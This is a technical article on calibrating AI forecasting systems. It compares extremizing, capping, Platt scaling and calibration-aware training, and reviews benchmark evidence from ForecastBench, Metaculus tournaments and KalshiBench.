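The theoretical factor improved both scores and did almost as well as one chosen with hindsight. Extremizing from the base rate did better still. But Sevilla calculated that base rate, 36%, from the same questions, so a forecaster would not have known it exactly at the time. This is less of a problem because the share of Metaculus questions that resolved yes had been fairly stable.

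When Sevilla showed Neyman a draft, Neyman questioned whether the worst-case guarantee was the right goal and advised estimating the factor from data. One of the researchers who proved the theorem later suggested extremizing less when the forecasts are close together, since the experts then probably know the same things. That could work if experts disagree because they have different private information. But in the 2022 study, Satopää and colleagues attribute most disagreement among superforecasters to noise, which would make it a poor reason to extremize.

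### Do language models hedge toward 50%?

The investment firm Bridgewater makes the strongest claim that AI forecasts need extremizing. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents, usually running OpenAI's o3, search the news independently and forecast the same event. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and can revise the average if it is highly confident in the change. A final step extremizes the result.

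Alur and colleagues say that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event whose true probability is 85%. They think the likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer.

Their two examples support the claim only weakly. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. It did rise, but the model had estimated that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 forecast whether a 14-year-old swimming record would last another month. It calculated a more than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week, then reduced its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. That is closer to hedging, although the month included the Paris Olympics, when a record was more likely to fall.

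The benchmark results are better evidence. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which also includes forecasts by people. They took the factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. They also fitted corrections to the benchmark, leaving out each question in turn, and to a separate set of forecasting questions. The Brier score without correction was 0.1140.

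| Correction | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized average of log-odds | 0.1085 | not tested | not tested |
| Isotonic regression | not applicable | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The fixed theoretical factor achieved about 93% of the improvement from fitting on the same benchmark, while the correction fitted elsewhere achieved about half. A developer with no relevant track record would therefore have done better with the fixed factor than with a correction fitted to someone else's data.

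Some of the improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 may come from the supervisor, because 0.1140 is also the score of a simple average of the ten forecasts and 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, including the supervisor. The extremized average of log-odds is a cleaner comparison because it uses only the ten original forecasts. It scored 0.1085, so extremizing probably accounts for most of the gain.

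That doesn't prove that each model hedges, because an average of ten forecasts can be too close to 50% even if none of the ten is. Averaging percentages pulls the result toward 50%, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the underconfidence, since the median of the ten forecasts scored 0.1138, almost the same as the mean. But the agents searched independently, so their average may not have reflected all of their combined evidence, as in the bankruptcy example. To test for hedging directly, a developer could check whether single forecasts have a calibration slope well above 1.

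The human forecasts also cast doubt on the training explanation. Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, who are not trained by reinforcement learning. The best factor was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. Extra hedging by the model could explain the difference, but most of the need for extremizing was common to both.

The 1.72 figure seems to contradict the Good Judgment Project, where teams of superforecasters needed no extremizing. The two groups may have shared different amounts of information. Each ForecastBench question also had only about eight superforecasters, and Alur and colleagues chose 1.72 because it gave the best score on those same questions. The figure is therefore better evidence of what would have worked on this benchmark than of whether superforecasters are generally too cautious.

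### When extremizing backfires

Extremizing makes a forecast worse whenever it was on the wrong side of 50%. On one of InfoDelphi's test questions, agents gave a 68% probability to an event that didn't happen. Extremizing by a factor of √3 would have raised the forecast to 79% and the Brier penalty from 0.46 to 0.62. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and conclude that better evidence and reasoning matter more than the correction.

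Even a perfectly calibrated system will make some forecasts on the wrong side, so the developer needs to know how often this happens. The table shows how often forecasts at each level must come true for a factor of √3 to improve the expected score.

| Stated forecast | After extremizing | Brier score improves above | Log score improves above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
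| 95% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.48% | 99.71% |

For forecasts near 70%, the Brier score and the log score give nearly the same result, but they differ more near certainty. If forecasts of 99% fail 0.4% of the time, extremizing them improves the Brier score but worsens the log score.

The same thing can happen to a whole track record. Suppose a system makes 700 forecasts at 70%, of which 80% come true, and 300 at 99%, of which 97% come true. It is too cautious about the first group and too confident about the second. Extremizing by √3 improves its Brier score from 0.128 to 0.121 but worsens its log score from 0.413 to 0.422. The Brier score mostly reflects the gain on the moderate forecasts. In the log score, the nine mistakes made at 99% outweigh that gain, because extremizing raises the penalty for each from 4.61 to 7.96. The Brier improvement on ForecastBench therefore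 does not guarantee that the AIA correction would help someone who cares most about avoiding confident errors.

A cap solves this problem. If the developer extremizes first and then limits every forecast to 99%, the forecasts in the second group return to their original values. The system keeps its gain on the first group, and its log score improves to 0.395.

Raising confidence carries a different risk for rare events. Multiplying the log odds by √3 lowers a forecast of 2% to 0.12%, which is a serious mistake if 2% was right. Mellers and colleagues warn against heavily extremizing forecasts of events whose sizes follow a power law, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. Past records can understate the danger of such events because the worst cases are so uncommon.

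A system that is already overconfident has the most to lose. The table applies a factor of √3 to the two track records.

| | Record A, Brier | Record A, log | Record B, Brier | Record B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.1733 | 0.574 | 0.1186 | 0.395 |
| Extremized by √3 | 0.1863 | 0.794 | 0.1222 | 0.485 |
| Constant base-rate forecast | 0.1855 | 0.558 | 0.1411 | 0.456 |

Extremizing makes record A worse than a constant base-rate forecast on both scores. It raises record B's Brier score by only 3% but its log score by 23%, which makes the log score worse than that of the base-rate forecast. The theorem behind √3 assumes that each expert uses their own evidence correctly, and neither of these systems does. The √3 factor has also failed in later tests on real AI forecasts, so its success on ForecastBench doesn't justify applying it to a system whose errors nobody has measured.

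## The case for changing training or questioning

Caps, shrinkage, fitted corrections and extremizing all adjust a probability after the model has produced it. One objection is that they don't fix the cause of the error. If training made the model overconfident, its developer could change the training or ask for the probability in a way that avoids the problem.

### How post-training creates overconfidence

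Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. The token probabilities of base models are often fairly well calibrated, as expected, since pretraining scores them with the log score.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE of the models' answer probabilities rose from 0.062 before post-training to 0.193 after it, and to 0.220 when the researchers also used the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same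 steps.

Written confidence also got worse, but it was already poor. When the researchers asked the models for the percentage chance that each option was correct, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. Going back to the base model would therefore not give a developer reliable written percentages.

Overconfidence comes partly from human preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces it to a bias against expressions of uncertainty among the people who compare responses during post-training. Developers train a reward model to predict such preferences, then use it to score the assistant's responses. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested favoured high stated confidence, even when two responses differed only in their confidence scores.

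Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading by accuracy adds to the problem by rewarding unwarranted guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a guess with a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.

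The training algorithm can cause overconfidence even if the reward is a proper score. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 80% and 95%. Under the log score, the 95% forecast scores 0.17 higher if the event happens and 1.39 lower if it doesn't, so it scores 0.14 lower on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size, so training favors the 95% forecast because it scores higher four times out of five.

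Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small model to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its expected calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw a similar effect on questions from Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division.

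The strongest evidence for fixing the cause of overconfidence comes from a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, in which standard GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. Events with true chances of 60% and 95% would both end up at 99%, and no later correction could separate them.

### Changing the question

A developer can sometimes reduce a model's overconfidence without any training, by moving the answer it is judging into the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were that a given answer to a question was correct. They put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They asked for confidence in three ways, and with all three the models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message. The table shows how much the average ECE fell when the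 answer moved to the user's message.

| Test | Probability of the token "true" | Written percentage | Phrase from "very low" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| School mathematics, six open models | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

The paper's claim that the method improves calibration "by up to 26%" refers to the 0.261 in the table, the best of these results. This is a fall of 26 percentage points in ECE, not a relative reduction.

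The MMLU test also favours any method that lowers confidence, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question and three of the four are always wrong. But the ECE also fell by 0.063 to 0.181 in a version of MMLU without listed options, so the improvement isn't limited to this design. A more serious limitation is that confidence depended little on whether the answer was right. Moving the answer therefore has much the same effect as lowering the intercept in Platt scaling, but it needs no past outcomes.

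The models were still overconfident with the new question. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. A developer who adopts the new question will probably still need a correction, and should fit it to replies to that question, because the old correction would lower confidence too much.

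Other changes to the prompt have helped less. Igoe and colleagues told models to start from a prior of 50%, the true base rate for the biological hypotheses in their study. Calibration improved modestly, but the models got worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward the stated confidence as well as the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined a point for a correct answer with the Brier score:

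reward = y − (p − y)²

The stated confidence is p, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest at p = q, where it equals q². A model therefore earns more reward both by stating its confidence accurately and by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

The reward must include a point for a correct answer. With the Brier score alone, an answer with probability q of being right earns −q(1−q) on average when the stated confidence is also q. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns −0.24 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if its stated confidence is 0%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell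 almost to zero.

Too large a Brier penalty can do similar damage on hard questions. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes 2q² − q, which is negative whenever q, the chance of a correct answer, is below 50%. The model then earns more reward on those questions by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On questions about supplied texts, some of them incomplete, Tan and colleagues found that doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones.

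Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions of the same kind, then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets. They compared training with their reward to ordinary training for correct answers. They also trained a second model of the same size to estimate how likely the first model's answers were to be right.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
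|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Including calibration in the reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gain in AUROC matters most for the choice between training and correction, because temperature or Platt scaling would have left AUROC at 0.50. Better prompting would not have achieved the same result either. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, without retraining it, lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

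The second model, which judged the answers afterwards, was a stronger alternative to training the original model, with an ECE nearly as low. In a similar experiment on mathematics, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the judge had the better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Training the original model therefore isn't always the best way to improve discrimination, although it avoids running two large models for every question.

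### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions are useful for training because events eventually show how good each forecast was. Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. They used each question once, in date order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model. Polymarket's prices still did much better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

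The choice of scoring rule affects the result. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions, once with each of five proper scoring rules, and tested each version on 965 others.

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
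| Log score | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Score that concentrates on forecasts near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |

All five scores reward the same forecast in theory, but a short training run doesn't reach that optimum. The score that concentrates on forecasts near 50% gives little incentive to correct extreme ones, and training with it left most of the calibration error in place. The difference between the log and Brier rewards is less certain, because the main comparison used only one training run for each.

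Some of the improvement may reflect the base rate. About 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. A fitted intercept could have produced that part of the gain. It could not have raised the AUROC, but the AUROC rose only slightly.

Developers also need to make sure that the model's training data didn't include the outcomes of the test questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in pretraining data and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

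### Training on corrected probabilities

A developer who already corrects a model's forecasts has to decide whether to reward the original numbers or the corrected ones. Suppose the model reports r, the system publishes g(r), and the reward is a strictly proper score of g(r). If the true chance is q, the expected reward is highest when g(r) = q, so the model's best report is the value that g turns into q:

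r = g⁻¹(q)

Training therefore undoes the correction. If g halves the log-odds, the best reports for true chances of 55%, 75% and 91% are 60%, 90% and 99%, the same overconfident figures as in record A. The published forecasts would be right, but the training would not push the model to become less overconfident. A model that was well calibrated before would learn to exaggerate. If the developer later removed the correction, or another product used the original reports, users would see the exaggerated figures.

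The argument depends on g having an inverse, as does the theory in *Composite Binary Losses* (2009). Linear shrinkage has an inverse only over part of the range. With a target of 50% and w = 0.8, no published forecast can exceed 90%, so 100% is the best report whenever the true chance is above 90%.

When a report is at or beyond a cap's limits, the original figure can't be recovered from the capped one. Under a 97% cap, every report of 97% or more earns the same reward for a given outcome, so the reward doesn't teach the model to distinguish between claims in that range.

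The cap can also prevent the model from unlearning its overconfidence, making the errors it was supposed to contain the hardest for training to fix. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and the model samples eight reports, all above the 97% cap. All eight earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning that compares samples can't correct them, although every report is too high. The model learns only if at least one sample falls below the cap. If each sample has a 5% chance of falling below it, about a third of groups of eight will include one that does.

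*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a reward by averaging over users who require different levels of confidence before they accept an answer. The reward is strictly proper if every level has some weight. Capping the reward at 97% is like giving no weight to users who require more than 97% confidence.

Very loose limits do little harm. Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% when they computed rewards, which kept the log score finite and removed the training signal only in the narrow ranges outside those limits. They note that clipping also penalizes extreme overconfidence less than the full log score would. It is sensible to reward the model's original reports, clipping them no more than the score requires, and to apply any tighter cap only after training.

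### Costs and the case for combining methods

Training requires access to the model's weights, thousands of cases with known outcomes and expensive hardware. The 14-billion-parameter forecaster needed eight Nvidia H100 chips. Platt scaling needs a few hundred outcomes and runs on a laptop. On biological hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling came close to the calibration of a model trained on the Brier score but could not match its improvement in discrimination.

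The benefits may also not carry over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues achieved an ECE of 0.03, but it rose to 0.21 on other datasets, which is far too high for anyone who takes the stated percentages literally. Igoe and colleagues had more success when they trained a classifier on two biological fields and tested it on a third. It stayed calibrated but lost its ability to rank hypotheses. In all three fields, however, half the hypotheses were true, so the test did not involve a new base rate.

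A customer who uses a closed model through its provider's interface usually can't retrain it. But when they ask for its confidence, they can present the model's answer as the user's, then fit a correction to the replies. A developer who has the weights but little labelled data can use methods that choose a temperature from the better-calibrated base model and need no labels.

Developers who can retrain a model should still check whether correcting its confidence afterwards helps. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) reports that image classifiers did best with calibration-aware training followed by temperature scaling, but the best temperatures were very close to 1, so the scaling changed little. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) studied language models trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 100%. Temperature scaling made many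 of these models less well calibrated on the kind of text used to fit the temperature.

Keeping a correction fitted before retraining is especially risky. If retraining made record A's model well calibrated, the old temperature of 2 would make its forecasts too cautious, as the same temperature did to record B's 90% claims. The developer should discard the old correction, collect new outcomes from the retrained model, and apply a new correction only if it improves the score on held-out cases.

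## Which way AI forecasts err

Tests of AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026 found some forecasts too extreme and others too moderate. Single forecasts were usually overconfident or about right. The clearest case for raising confidence comes from a system that averages ten forecasts.

### Forecasts in the Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs its FutureEval tournament for AI bots every four months. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 forecasting questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. On the tournament's log-based scale, a bot that does as well as its competitors scores zero.

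In an early tournament, the professionals often gave probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. A forecaster who knows less should stay closer to 50%, so this difference alone doesn't show that the bots were underconfident.

A Metaculus review (2026) reports a more direct test on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Gains this large would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001 for both), so the bots' probabilities were miscalibrated.

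The review doesn't give the fitted slopes, and the gain alone doesn't show whether the correction raised or lowered confidence. Suppose a bot gives 80% to every event in a group. Replacing 80% with the observed rate improves the Brier score by 0.016 whether about 67% or about 93% of the events happen. The gain could also come from the intercept, if the bots leaned toward "yes" without being too extreme in general. The result supports fitting a correction but doesn't show whether to cap or extremize the forecasts.

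It also describes bots that are now out of date. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20.03 points per question. By spring 2026, the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points, small enough to be due to chance.

### The bot makers' surveys

After each tournament, Metaculus asks entrants how they built their bots. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* for fall 2025 has answers from 39 developers, 29 of whom won prizes. Among the winners, bots with a confidence cap tended to score higher (correlation +0.48, p = 0.005). Metaculus suggests that caps helped by limiting the damage from single confident mistakes.

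In spring 2026 that link was absent, and Metaculus found a negative link for extremizing that was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055). The table adds approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the correlations and the number of bots.

| Survey | Habit | Bots | Correlation with score | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025, prize winners | Capping | 29 | +0.48 | 0.14 to 0.72 |
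| Spring 2026 | Capping | 41 | −0.03 | −0.33 to 0.28 |
| Spring 2026 | Extremizing | 41 | −0.30 | −0.56 to 0.01 |

The two ranges for capping overlap between 0.14 and 0.28, so a weak benefit would be compatible with both surveys. The fall result also depends on very few bots. About seven of the top 15 (47%) used a cap, compared with about four in the lower half (29%).

A survey that tests many habits is likely to find some links by chance. The spring survey tested 33 features. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be an 82% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Metaculus found four, but none met its 0.05 threshold after it used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to adjust for the number of tests. The method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. Extremizing had the fifth-smallest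 p-value, so its adjusted value is about 0.055 × 33/5, or 0.36. This means that anyone who treated the five strongest links as real should expect roughly a third of them to be false.

The fall result for capping needs similar caution because it was the strongest link Metaculus found among the winners. If the fall survey also tested 33 independent features, there was about a 15% chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.005 by luck.

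The surveys also miss most of the losing bots. Only 48 of the 180 scored bots in the spring tournament appear in the analysis, and 62% of those won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating owners. Only prize winners had to answer the survey. A bot that lost hundreds of points on one confident mistake was unlikely to win a prize, so its maker was less likely to respond. If many such bots had no cap, the survey would understate the benefit of capping.

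Even a strong link wouldn't prove that a cap or extremizing caused the score, since developers who use one may also choose better models or do better research. In spring, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had a correlation of +0.42 with score, the highest of any feature. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* includes an entrant who came 20th in the fall with a simple bot and about 63rd in the spring. In between, the entrant had added extremizing, a blend with the Metaculus community's forecasts, and a rule to skip questions when the bot found too little research. Any of these could have caused the drop. Another entrant did better in spring with a bot that had adjustable extremizing, but they had also simplified the bot and moved to a newer model.

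Very different corrections also count as the same in the survey data, where bots with caps of 90% and 99.9% are both listed as capped. A developer can extremize forecasts and still cap them, so a benefit from capping wouldn't show that the bot's other forecasts were too extreme.

### Scoring the same forecasts twice

Developers can avoid most of these problems by scoring the same forecasts with and without a correction. The model, research and questions are then identical, so any difference in score comes from the correction.

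In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the log-odds of AI forecasts by √3, the factor that had helped the AIA Forecaster, which Alur also worked on. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and 1,344 concerned data series such as share prices. The two groups counted equally in the score. The multiplication worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

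This change is small for a test of this size. If the forecasts were well calibrated and spread evenly over 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the change would have a standard error of about 0.003. The result therefore doesn't establish that √3 does harm, but a true improvement of 0.0055, the AIA Forecaster's gain from extremizing its average, would be surprising.

Shrinkage didn't help GPT-5.1 much either. For each question, Yuan and colleagues generated a cluster of related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. They then shrank each forecast toward the cluster's average, by an amount that depended on how much ten repeated runs disagreed. This improved the Brier score by 0.9%. A version that allowed the amount of noise to vary by question improved it by 1.6%, while shrinking the log-odds worsened it by 2.3%. They designed these methods to remove random variation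 between runs, so the results don't measure how much shrinkage would correct errors that all the runs share.

Averaging the ten runs worked better, lowering the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Random variation between runs adds its variance to the expected Brier score, and averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of that variance. The gain of 0.00996 therefore implies that the noise in a single run had a variance of 0.0111, or a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. Extremizing a single run would magnify this noise along with any real information in the forecast.

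The experiment also helps test whether the model leans toward "yes". Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two numbers should have added up to 100%, but their sum was off by 21.6 points in single runs and 10.6 points in ten-run averages, measured as the square root of the average squared error. Averaging would not have removed a constant lean, so most of the inconsistency was random. The two figures imply that about 8.5 points would remain after averaging unlimited runs. Because squaring removes the sign of each error, they don't show whether that remainder is a lean toward "yes" or toward "no".

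### Gemini and Kimi

Murphy found even less to correct in the forecasts of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The current version of the paper uses 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025 and combines several runs on each. Neither ordinary Platt scaling nor a version with separate offsets for each question source clearly improved the forecasts overall.

Murphy also tried a rule that shrinks the combined forecast toward 50% when the runs disagree. Cross-validation, which chooses settings on some questions and checks them on others, selected no shrinkage. The rule could only lower confidence, so the result doesn't show whether extremizing would have helped.

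Before any of these corrections, Murphy's agent capped Gemini's forecasts, and in the main tests it also received the current market price for questions that had one. A system without these features might need more correction.

Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved slightly in preliminary tests. The table shows the gains Murphy reports on the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a higher index is better.

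| Correction to Kimi K2.5 | Gain with market prices | Gain without market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Platt scaling with an offset for each source | 0.98 | 1.80 |

For a system that starts with an index of 70, or a Brier score of 0.09, these gains would lower the Brier score by 0.004 to 0.010. Murphy explains that a market price already contains a lot of information, which leaves less for calibration to correct. The offsets added only about 0.3 points, so most of the gain came from the correction that all sources shared.

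### KalshiBench

The strongest evidence of overconfidence comes from KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions on which Nel tested five models. Some models seem to have reported confidence in their own answers instead of the probability of "yes", so the table counts a 5% chance of "yes" with the answer "no" as 95% confidence in "no".

| Model | Average confidence | Answers right | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
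|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident. Answers with more than 90% confidence should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that meant.

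Claude Opus 4.5 appears to have followed the instruction to state the probability of "yes", since 177 of its 300 forecasts were below 50%. We can therefore check both ends of the scale, and it was overconfident at both. When it gave events less than a 10% chance, its forecasts averaged 5%, but the events happened 19% of the time. When it gave them more than a 90% chance, its forecasts averaged 95%, but the events happened 70% of the time.

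Nel sorted the forecasts into ten groups. A line fitted to those groups on the log-odds scale has a slope of about 0.48 (standard error 0.09), so Claude's overconfidence was about as severe as record A's. The next table uses each group's average forecast to show how different corrections would change Claude's Brier score.

| Correction to Claude Opus 4.5 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.227 |
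| Extremizing by √3 | 0.246 |
| Halving the log-odds | 0.219 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the same questions | 0.215 |
| Constant forecast at the base rate | 0.241 |

Extremizing would have made Claude's forecasts worse than a constant forecast at the base rate. Halving the log-odds, a simple rule that a developer could have chosen in advance, would have helped. The Platt result is probably too favourable, because the line was fitted to the same 300 outcomes used to score it.

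Nel's models received only the question and its description, while the bots in the Metaculus tournaments and the systems built by Yuan and Murphy could search for news. A model without news should be less certain about recent events, and Nel's models didn't lower their confidence enough to account for this. The result therefore applies best to products whose models forecast without search. But search doesn't always prevent overconfidence. One FutureEval entrant switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the spring tournament and blamed the model's overconfidence for a poor result.

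### Why the results disagree

The main tests differed in their models, number of forecasts and questions. The table includes results for the AIA Forecaster and InfoDelphi, which shrinks its forecasts toward 30%.

| System | News search | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench | No | Single | Strongly overconfident |
| GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench | Yes | Single | Slightly worse with √3, little gain from shrinkage |
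| Gemini 3.1 Pro on ForecastBench | Yes | Several combined | No clear gain from Platt scaling |
| AIA Forecaster on ForecastBench | Yes | Average of ten | Better with √3 |
| InfoDelphi on FutureX | No, it received documents | Average of three after discussion | Better with shrinkage |

Averaging explains part of the disagreement, because it reduces noise and therefore the need to shrink forecasts. Suppose that the true chances of events have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and that each run adds the 10.5 points of noise estimated for GPT-5.1. The best linear correction would move a single forecast 15% of the way to the base rate, but a ten-run average only 2% of the way.

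Another possible reason the AIA Forecaster and InfoDelphi needed opposite corrections is that their agents shared different amounts of evidence. This isn't the full explanation, because Murphy's agents ran independently, like the AIA Forecaster's, and their combined forecasts had no clear miscalibration. Murphy's runs may have agreed with each other more than the AIA Forecaster's did. Giving Gemini a structured summary of its evidence to update at each step cut the average standard deviation between runs on market questions from 9.4 to 3.0 points.

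Calibration also depends on the model. On KalshiBench, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 points for Qwen3-235B, even though both had the same questions and prompt. The AIA Forecaster mostly used o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, so newer models may not need the extremizing it did.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when different kinds of questions are pooled. Suppose a system gives 80% to 500 questions from a prediction market, of which 70% resolve yes, and 80% to another 500 about economic data, of which 90% resolve yes. Overall, 80% resolve yes, so the system appears calibrated and a single correction would do nothing. Correcting the two sets separately, to 70% and 90%, would improve the Brier score by 0.01. This is why Murphy cautions that the lack of an overall gain for Gemini doesn't rule out gains on particular subsets.

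Base rates also affect which correction works, as with InfoDelphi's 30% target, and they can vary widely within one benchmark. In KalshiBench, 40% of all questions resolved yes, compared with 21% of those about elections and 60% of those about companies. Correcting toward 40% would raise low election forecasts that may already have been too high.

Tests on past events can also make a system look more cautious than it would be in live use. If a search result reveals part of the outcome, forecasts of 80% will come true more often than they would for events still in the future. The fitted slope will then be too high, which may lead to extremizing that live forecasts don't need. Even a small share of leaks can matter, because a single article can reveal the answer to a question. The AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, according to Metaculus, and Murphy's audit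 found them in 1.5% of the results the agent kept.

A developer should therefore measure the final forecast that users will see, after any averaging and with the model and search tools already in place. High forecasts, low forecasts and each large group of questions are also worth checking separately. For a system like Murphy's Gemini agent, it may be best to leave the probabilities unchanged.

### Fair comparisons with human forecasters

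Recalibration can determine whether an AI system appears to beat people. A Metaculus review discusses a system by Phan and colleagues that forecast 177 past Metaculus questions. The system's Brier score was 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after, while the human crowd scored 0.0952. The correction moved the AI from behind the crowd to ahead of it, but nobody recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

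The crowd's score was only 0.0018 worse than the AI's. Extremizing the crowd's forecasts could plausibly have closed that gap, since crowds often need it, and the AIA Forecaster's developers found that a similar correction helped even superforecasters. Metaculus also notes that an informal attempt to repeat the result on different questions failed, and that the search results may have revealed some of the outcomes.

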